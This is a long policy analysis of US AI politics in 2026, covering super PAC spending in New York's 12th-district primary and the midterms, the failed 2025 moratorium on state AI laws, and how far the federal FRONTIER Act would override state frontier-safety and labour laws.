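Alex Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025. Bores then ran for Congress in the 12th district, a safely Democratic part of Manhattan where the primary on 23 June would in effect decide the election.

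According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, Bores wanted independent safety tests for frontier models and contingency plans that might include a kill switch. In April he also proposed taxing AI use and shares in frontier companies to fund direct payments compensating for lost jobs.

Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, for taking donations from Palantir's employees and for having the support of rival super PACs. Transformer compares this with the cryptocurrency industry's campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. That industry spent more than $40 million to defeat Brown and warn other politicians not to cross it.

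Super PACs that favour AI safety responded to the attack by spending more than $19 million in support of Bores. Transformer attributes over $13 million of this to Jobs and Democracy, while NDTV Profit later put Public First's spending on the race at $15 million. Another group, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and a group backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism spent $2.5 million. Guardrails Alliance added $250,000.

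One of Bores's own advertisements was about Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Neither that advertisement nor the attacks over Palantir dealt with weapons or loss of control. Bores's campaign therefore took the kind of "side road" that Sherman recommends, using harm to a child to interest voters in regulation.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by 39.1 percent to 34, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Lasher had been the favourite from the start. He had worked for Hochul and Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman, and both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also supported him with at least $10 million. Bores's allies outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but adding Bloomberg's money to Leading the Future's $8 million makes outside money nearly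 equal on the two sides.

It's difficult to tell whether any of this money changed the result. Bores trailed by nine points in an April poll, but by May every poll had the two within four points and some had Bores ahead. Much of the safety groups' spending came after that, near the end of the race, and he still lost by about five points. Leading the Future may have helped him at first by making him nationally known. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 percent when the network entered the race in November to 31 percent on the day before the vote.

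The primary shows that a strong record on AI safety and a great deal of money were not enough to beat a well-connected rival in a heavily Democratic district. It provides very little evidence about swing voters or Republicans. Voters also did not have to choose between regulation and no regulation, since Lasher, whom Leading the Future had helped to elect, supported a national moratorium on building data centres and a wage insurance programme. In his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race.

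Its victory also cost the network future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of giving a further $25 million, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again. Still, the warning may have worked on some other candidates. Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* cites a September Politico report that Democratic advisers were privately telling candidates in competitive seats to avoid AI regulation for fear of attack advertisements. Yet Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis cited in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). A candidate could follow the advisers' advice and still run such advertisements by attacking data centres without mentioning frontier models.

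### The October letter

On 7 October, Guardrails Action and other progressive groups publicly warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). The candidates were Aaron Flint, a Montana Republican, Jay Feely, an Arizona Republican, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

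Public First offers politicians help if they support regulation, while this approach threatens them if they side with the industry. The threat costs less, since a few well-publicised defeats may worry many other candidates. But it can produce shallow commitments, because a candidate can refuse the industry's money and promise "guardrails" without having a view on whether the government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model.

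### How the candidates did in November

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, which gave them 30 in total and their first majority since 2011.

Gage reports that all five candidates whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election lost. Four were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so they might have lost anyway. One of them was Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, who lost to Sherrod Brown, whom the cryptocurrency industry had targeted two years earlier.

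Gomez's defeat is more interesting because he was a Democrat, so a national swing against Republicans can't explain it, though local issues or a general mood against incumbents might. Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, beat him with $300,000 in support from the alliance, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won. The winners included two state legislators who wrote important AI legislation, Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. The network supported candidates from both parties, but its Republicans did much worse than its Democrats. Most of the Republicans lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

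Public First's spending could also alienate progressives. In the March primaries it spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina hold off a progressive challenger, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Foushee co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, so the choice made sense for a group focused on regulation, but a progressive organiser might see it as another case of AI money protecting an incumbent. Guardrails Alliance's success against Gomez, by contrast, gives moderate Democrats a reason to distrust that group.

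Leading the Future had the best record, with 41 of its 48 candidates elected to Congress at the time of NDTV Profit's count, but many of them held safe seats. It and a linked super PAC spent heavily to defend Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, but she lost. Some of the winners it backed also disagreed with it. For example, it spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

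### What the exit poll measured

Accounts of NBC's exit poll differ on whether the issue was data centres (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*) or AI and data centres (Broadband Breakfast, *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message*, 2026; Lau and colleagues). In the poll, 23 percent of voters said the issue was "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called it a "major" factor. Either way, the answers don't show how many of these voters were worried about catastrophic risk.

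The combined 56 percent for AI and data centres was also the lowest figure among the five issues in the poll, far behind government corruption at 90 percent and the cost of living at 89. Voters in that poll could call as many issues important as they liked. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), an opinion article, cites a New York Times/Siena survey that made people rank issues, in which AI and data centres came 19th.

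Voters were hostile to data centres, restricting them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. However, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, 21 of the measures were in Ohio and some only changed zoning or required approval. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that data centres represented voters' fear of being replaced by AI and losing their jobs, as well as rising energy prices.

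An August survey of 1,000 adults gives his explanation only limited support. Respondents explained their opposition in their own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, the researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, reports that 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its makers. Job losses were not among the main reasons reported.

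Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, whom some Democrats mention as a presidential candidate, said in his victory speech that "tech titans build bunkers" while they warn that their own creation risks human extinction. He used the danger mainly to accuse billionaires of hypocrisy, which suits Guardrails Alliance's populism better than an appeal to Republicans.

### Why Republicans still matter

Democratic control makes it easier to get hearings and votes on AI bills, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Even if all 56 Democrats supported an AI bill, they would need four Republicans to pass it. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and roughly 31 in the House. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, correctly noted the 60-vote requirement after the election and told advocates to build a broad coalition. His employers benefit when AI bills are hard to pass.

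The executive branch also remains Republican. Trump's appointees will keep licensing chip exports and running the government's tests of frontier models, whichever party chairs the committees. Democrats can demand documents and question officials, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has promised many subpoenas, but a subpoena can't force an agency to test a model.

Advocates who had courted Republicans still need them, though the election has changed which approach is likely to work. Many Republicans in competitive seats lost, and most of those who remain have less to fear from Democrats. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republican voters opposed having a new data centre nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Advocates therefore can't easily pressure a Republican senator by warning that he will lose votes over the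 issue.

A Republican primary is a more believable threat. In June, Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of Utah's Senate, lost his primary 43 percent to 34 after championing a huge AI campus north of the Great Salt Lake. But residents were worried about scarce water and the power grid, so his defeat may not help safety advocates much. Their national-security argument is probably still more useful with administration officials, who don't face primaries.

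After the election, AI safety advocates first turned to the left. Within days, more than 50 groups wrote to the Democratic leaders of both chambers about who should chair the committees that deal with AI. ARI and Encode led the effort with the progressive group Demand Progress and the Tech Oversight Project, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. The signatories wanted chairs who would support binding rules to protect "workers, consumers, and children" from advanced AI, preserve stronger state laws and refuse money from industry-backed super PACs such as Leading the Future.

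The letter mentions workers, but its reported demands include neither a right to bargain nor a limit on automation, and none of the four groups leading it is a union. Representative Casar listed jobs first when he said that the new majority must protect "Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, came closer to the safety advocates' programme by asking for mandatory incident reports and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

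ARI and Encode had good reason to write to Democratic leaders, who choose the Democratic chairs. The demand about money could still complicate relations within the coalition, because Public First depends heavily on Anthropic and a politician might reasonably ask why one AI company's money is acceptable and another's isn't. The new majority may also be tempted to legislate without Republicans. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models, and may advance it without her Republican co-author.

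## Federal bills to override state AI laws, from the 2025 moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Trahan is rewriting parts of the FRONTIER Act, including how far it would override state law. Unions and safety advocates both want states to keep the power to regulate AI, and both opposed Congress's first attempt to take it away, which failed in 2025. The FRONTIER Act puts more strain on their agreement because it would give safety advocates federal rules for frontier models in exchange for some of that power.

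### The 99–1 vote against the moratorium

The moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The House passed it in 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill, and opposition gained strength only afterwards. Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She later called the moratorium a violation of states' rights.

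Other Republicans had more specific fears. Angela Paxton, a state senator in Texas, said the moratorium would undo a child-protection law that her legislature had just passed, and that the legislature would not meet again for two years. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors told congressional leaders that they supported American dominance in AI but would not give up their power to protect their citizens. Bannon objected to leaving "tech bros" unregulated for a decade.

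Some religious conservatives disliked the technology itself. Joe Allen, who later worked with Humans First, said it was blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. But not all religious opponents of the moratorium wanted to slow AI down. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House that May said they wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly".

On the left, Senators Sanders and Markey opposed the moratorium alongside unions. The unions were then asking state legislatures for laws on driverless vehicles and on the use of software to fire workers, and the ten-year moratorium could have blocked both kinds of law.

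Republicans had enough senators to pass the budget bill without Democratic votes, but Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed the moratorium. Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly supported it, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the moratorium to five years and add some exemptions. The deal fell apart after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so on 1 July 2025.

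Far fewer senators disliked the idea than that margin suggests. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that by about one in the morning everyone had realised the moratorium didn't have enough votes. After that, senators who had been willing to accept it had little reason to defend it.

Safety groups' contribution is hard to measure. Woolf quotes people from ARI and the AI Policy Network, but in his account the decisive pressure came from conservatives, who talked mostly about children and the power of technology companies. The safety groups gained a great deal from a coalition they did not lead. Its members only had to agree on removing one provision, so none had to accept another's agenda.

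### The executive order and the White House framework

Technology companies tried again that autumn, this time wanting Congress to put preemption in the annual defence bill. In November Trump called for "one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

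Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He used it to direct the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and to cut off states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes both the order and the framework.

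Neither measure overrides a state law by itself. A court would have to strike the law down or Congress would have to pass a statute. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued throughout that the president has no power to "eliminate" state laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as already preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission had no such authority either.

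States may still have given way under pressure. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, a frontier-safety bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia later unseated a sitting Republican senator by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

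### The June draft

On 4 June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have set safety rules for developers that had trained a frontier model and earned at least $500 million a year. In return, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. States could still have regulated models once they were in use.

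Safety advocates could reasonably have been tempted to accept the draft, which would have written CAISI, the government's testing centre, into law with $100 million a year and put it in charge of an auditing system. The Institute for Law & AI describes CAISI's proposed role as quasi-regulatory. ARI's position allows some preemption once strong federal rules exist. If safety groups had accepted these terms while unions refused, the two groups, allies in 2025, would have been on opposite sides.

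They both refused. Shuler said any attempt to "tie the hands of states" in protecting working people was unacceptable. Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a founder of Public First, used almost the same words and called it a "generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Alliance for Secure AI also wanted states to keep leading. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

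Accounts differed on what the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave state frontier laws such as Illinois's SB 315 in place, but Trahan's office, the better authority, said it would replace the laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Her office also named California's AB 2013 among the laws the draft would reach, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Although the draft's text left the use of AI to the states, it still threatened AB 2013, a training-data law that voice actors had supported.

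### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft that summer. The House Science Committee approved 11 bills that contained most of it, on subjects such as research and training. The frontier-safety part became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. SB 1047 used the same figure, but the federal bill also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through rewarded trial and error. This partly answers the complaint that training thresholds miss models like OpenAI's o1. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold and not lower it, so if developers learn to train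 equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

The bill has three levels of duties, and larger companies would also have to meet those of smaller ones. Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on it, including risk assessments, by the day of release, and notify the government of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. They would also have to send the government a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

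The largest developers, those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation". The verifier would check whether the company follows its own plan, as an ordinary auditor does, but would also judge whether the plan is good enough. It would report at least every six months.

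The standard for "good enough" may worry safety advocates. A developer would have to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If a company plausibly claims that its next model will cure several cancers, the verifier could accept more risk than it would for a model with smaller claimed benefits. Nobody can measure the benefits or the risks with much confidence.

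The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

These powers cover more of the Hugging Face attack than the AI Kill Switch Act would have. OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control even though the model was unreleased and the trouble began in a test. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, because the bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing models,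 according to Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

National-security officials would find much of the bill convenient. Developers could withhold sensitive details from public reports and delay a report while a release was confidential for security reasons. Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk, so the Pentagon's use of a model would largely be exempt. However, the bill's emergency orders would be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could probably still use export controls to keep a model from foreigners, but officials would have somewhat less freedom to pressure developers informally.

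### Two state laws under the bill

Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, and incident reports. The bill doesn't define "new". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so the sponsors, at least, intend the clause to cover laws that states have already passed.

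Other clauses, known as savings clauses, would let states continue to apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate how deployers and users employ AI, protect children, and decide how their own governments buy and use AI. A state could therefore require its agencies to negotiate with unions before adopting AI, which is one of the AFL-CIO's priorities.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual outside audits of whether frontier developers follow their safety rules, starting in 2028. Section 9(b) would override it because it requires developers to undergo an outside audit of how they manage catastrophic risk. The safety advocates who supported SB 315 would get a federal audit instead, which would be deeper and more frequent than Illinois's for the largest developers. But Illinois could no longer tighten its own rules if federal auditors turned out to be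 lax.

The timing could also leave a gap. Section 9 has no separate start date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. A company could stop following SB 53 up to a year before it had to publish a federal framework.

If a supermarket buys software that scores its staff and the software recommends dismissing a cashier, a state rule on automated dismissal, such as California's SB 947, would require a manager to check the result against other evidence first. This duty falls on the supermarket as a deployer and is unrelated to catastrophic risk, so section 9(b) doesn't reach it, and the savings clause for deployers also protects it. If the supermarket had built the software itself, the federal bill would class it as a developer, but the rule still wouldn't fall into any of the three areas.

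Trahan's outline of 19 November proposes floor preemption, which would let stand any state law more protective than the federal one. That changes the result for Illinois but not for the supermarket. If Illinois audited developers too small for the federal audit, for example, that part of SB 315 would survive. The rest might not, because the federal verifier could be stricter than an Illinois auditor. Someone would have to decide which law protects people better, and lawyers could dispute that for years.

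| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws on how developers build models, for three years unless Congress renews | Duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Laws less protective than the federal one |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Overridden, according to Trahan's office | Overridden | Survives where it is stricter |
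| Rule on automated dismissal | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The ceiling in the July bill therefore threatens safety laws much more than labour laws. It would leave AB 2013 in place, since disclosing training data for copyright purposes has little to do with catastrophe. Read literally, it would also let a state require developers to be able to shut down their models, as SB 1047 would have, because that duty isn't a disclosure, an audit or a report. The sponsors may not have intended this, and a court might reject this reading.

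### Why unions may still object

Unions have reasons to oppose the ceiling even though it would not affect most of the laws they support. The bill's definition of incident reporting includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", which need not be catastrophic. Suppose a warehouse uses AI to set the pace of work, the software ignores a speed limit and several packers are hurt. A state could require the warehouse to report the injuries, but if it required the software's maker to report them, the maker could argue that federal law forbids the rule. EPIC's worry that courts might read "developer" broadly applies here too, because some companies, such as Waymo, both build and operate their systems.

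The state lawmakers who opposed the June draft expected the industry to "weaponize" the draft's preemption clause in court. That clause was broader, but even under a narrow clause a union would have to pay lawyers to defend the state laws it supports, and a legislator who fears a lawsuit may not introduce a bill.

Unions could also lose bargaining power. Technology companies badly want a single national standard, and Congress is unlikely to grant one without getting something in return. If safety advocates accept a federal limit on state laws in exchange for audits and emergency orders, unions will have less to offer when they ask for federal rules on surveillance or dismissal. The July bill has no such rules. Shuler had already rejected preemption of state power over both the "development and implementation" of AI, which covers more than the state power section 9(b) would remove.

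Some safety advocates supported the July version. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June clause, endorsed the bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan credited the group's criticism with improving it. Another critic of the draft, Nat Purser, called the July text the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower preemption. The endorsements show that some of the June opposition was about how broadly the bill would override state laws. The change was less likely to win over unions, because narrowing the clause gave them nothing new.

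### Two letters to Congress

The groups' letters show the limits of their agreement on state law. The union-led letter that the Economic Policy Institute published in spring 2026 praised bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and labour-market data. It did not call for tests of frontier models or mention weapons or loss of control.

The September letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies is nearly the reverse of the union-led letter. It demands binding standards and independent audits but makes no demands about jobs. Both groups of signatories asked for federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed. The union-led letter warned that a fixed federal framework would soon become obsolete, and the safety groups told the Senate not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

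Four organisations signed both letters: ARI, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen. The first three are safety groups, and ARI and Encode signed the union-led letter before the Future of Life Institute did. None of the unions on the first letter, which included the AFL-CIO, AFSCME, SEIU, UFCW and the American Federation of Teachers, signed the second. Indifference to frontier safety is only one possible explanation, because nobody has said whether the organisers asked them to sign, and SEIU and UFCW had backed SB 1047 even though it offered workers nothing.

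Signing the labour letter carried some risk for ARI, because the signatories accused the Trump administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs". Within about two months, ARI wrote to Trump to praise the idea of screening frontier models. A White House official could easily have compared the two letters, but there is no sign that anyone held the first against ARI. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose programme is mostly about national security, signed only the Senate letter.

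Public Knowledge also signed the Senate letter in September, after endorsing a bill with a ceiling in July. It may have thought the bill was the best available and still wanted a better one. The signatories also wanted stricter rules than the July bill's. They wanted government to set binding standards, while the bill would let developers choose their own risk thresholds within minimum requirements for their plans.

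### National risks for Washington, uses of AI for the states

Some state politicians would divide AI regulation between the federal government and the states by subject. The Republican governors who opposed the moratorium supported a national push for AI dominance as long as states could still protect their citizens. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, went further and told a panel on 1 December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

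This division could suit both of the safety advocates' potential allies. Unions could keep working through state legislatures on dismissal and surveillance. Security officials could deal with weapons and cyberattacks through one federal agency with access to classified information, instead of explaining the threat to regulators in several states. The July bill already largely follows this division.

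This division works less well for officials who mainly want fast adoption, because states would keep their rules on how AI is used. A state could still require a human operator in every driverless truck. It could also limit automated cranes at a port, although other federal law might prevent this. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, said America shouldn't regulate itself into falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", but the division would preserve a patchwork of state rules on use.

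The plan also depends on the federal government using its powers. If states gave up regulating catastrophic risk and a later commerce secretary chose not to issue orders or pursue violations, nobody else could write stricter rules on disclosure or audits. The July bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers that break the federal transparency rules, but states still could not make those rules stricter.

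Fiefia himself does not want states to stop regulating AI before Congress acts. He plans to reintroduce his Utah bill, which deals partly with catastrophic risk. Section 9(b) would forbid the core of that bill. On the same panel, he criticised the June draft's three-year preemption clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the July bill, whose ceiling has no end date.

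### The industry's case for one standard

Companies that operate nationwide say different state rules raise their costs without making anyone safer. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the panel that states may define AI products differently, and that some demand age checks while restricting the personal data needed to carry them out. He argued that small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from difficult states. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

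CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers preemption in general rather than the July bill. Rules on frontier-model audits would probably do very little to stop a hospital or a shop from adopting AI.

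Schruers's better arguments have the same problem. The July bill would leave child-safety rules to the states, so companies would still face conflicting age-check rules. Small businesses do not train frontier models, so they would gain almost nothing from section 9(b). The three laws that Trahan's office names as targets are a tiny share of the state laws the industry complains about. Congress would have to override rules on how businesses use AI to create the uniform market that CCIA wants, and unions would then have a great deal to lose.

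The leading developers may not need preemption much either. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI's Chris Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could create a national standard before Congress does. A company that already follows three similar laws might still prefer one regulator, but it has less reason to fight for one. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

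### The November outline and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action that summer. Subramanyam had wanted the committee to vote on it in September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could join the rest of the package for a floor vote in December. By the end of November, it was unclear whether he and Trahan still supported the same bill.

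Trahan's outline, released two weeks after the Democrats' victory in the midterms, would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, rather than a limit on state rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it would also expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November.

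These revisions match what the safety groups asked the Senate for in September, and unions also wanted the floor. The election probably explains more of the change than the letters do, since Trahan no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. Some Democrats may now want much more. Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed requiring AI companies to obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years.

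The floor removes most of what the bill offered Republicans and the industry. They could accept federal audits in exchange for escaping stricter state rules, but with a floor the industry would face both. Without some Republican support, Trahan's version will probably fail in the Senate, and Trump, who wants a minimally burdensome standard, could veto it. Jung argued in June that preemption would require bipartisan compromise, and the same is true of any federal safety law without preemption.

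If Congress passes nothing, the current bill expires in January and state laws remain, though the Justice Department may still challenge them in court. Unions could accept this for some time because they already expected to make their gains in the states. Safety advocates would keep the disclosure rules in California and New York and the coming audits in Illinois. But there would still be no federal power to stop a dangerous model in an emergency, which safety advocates and perhaps some security officials want.
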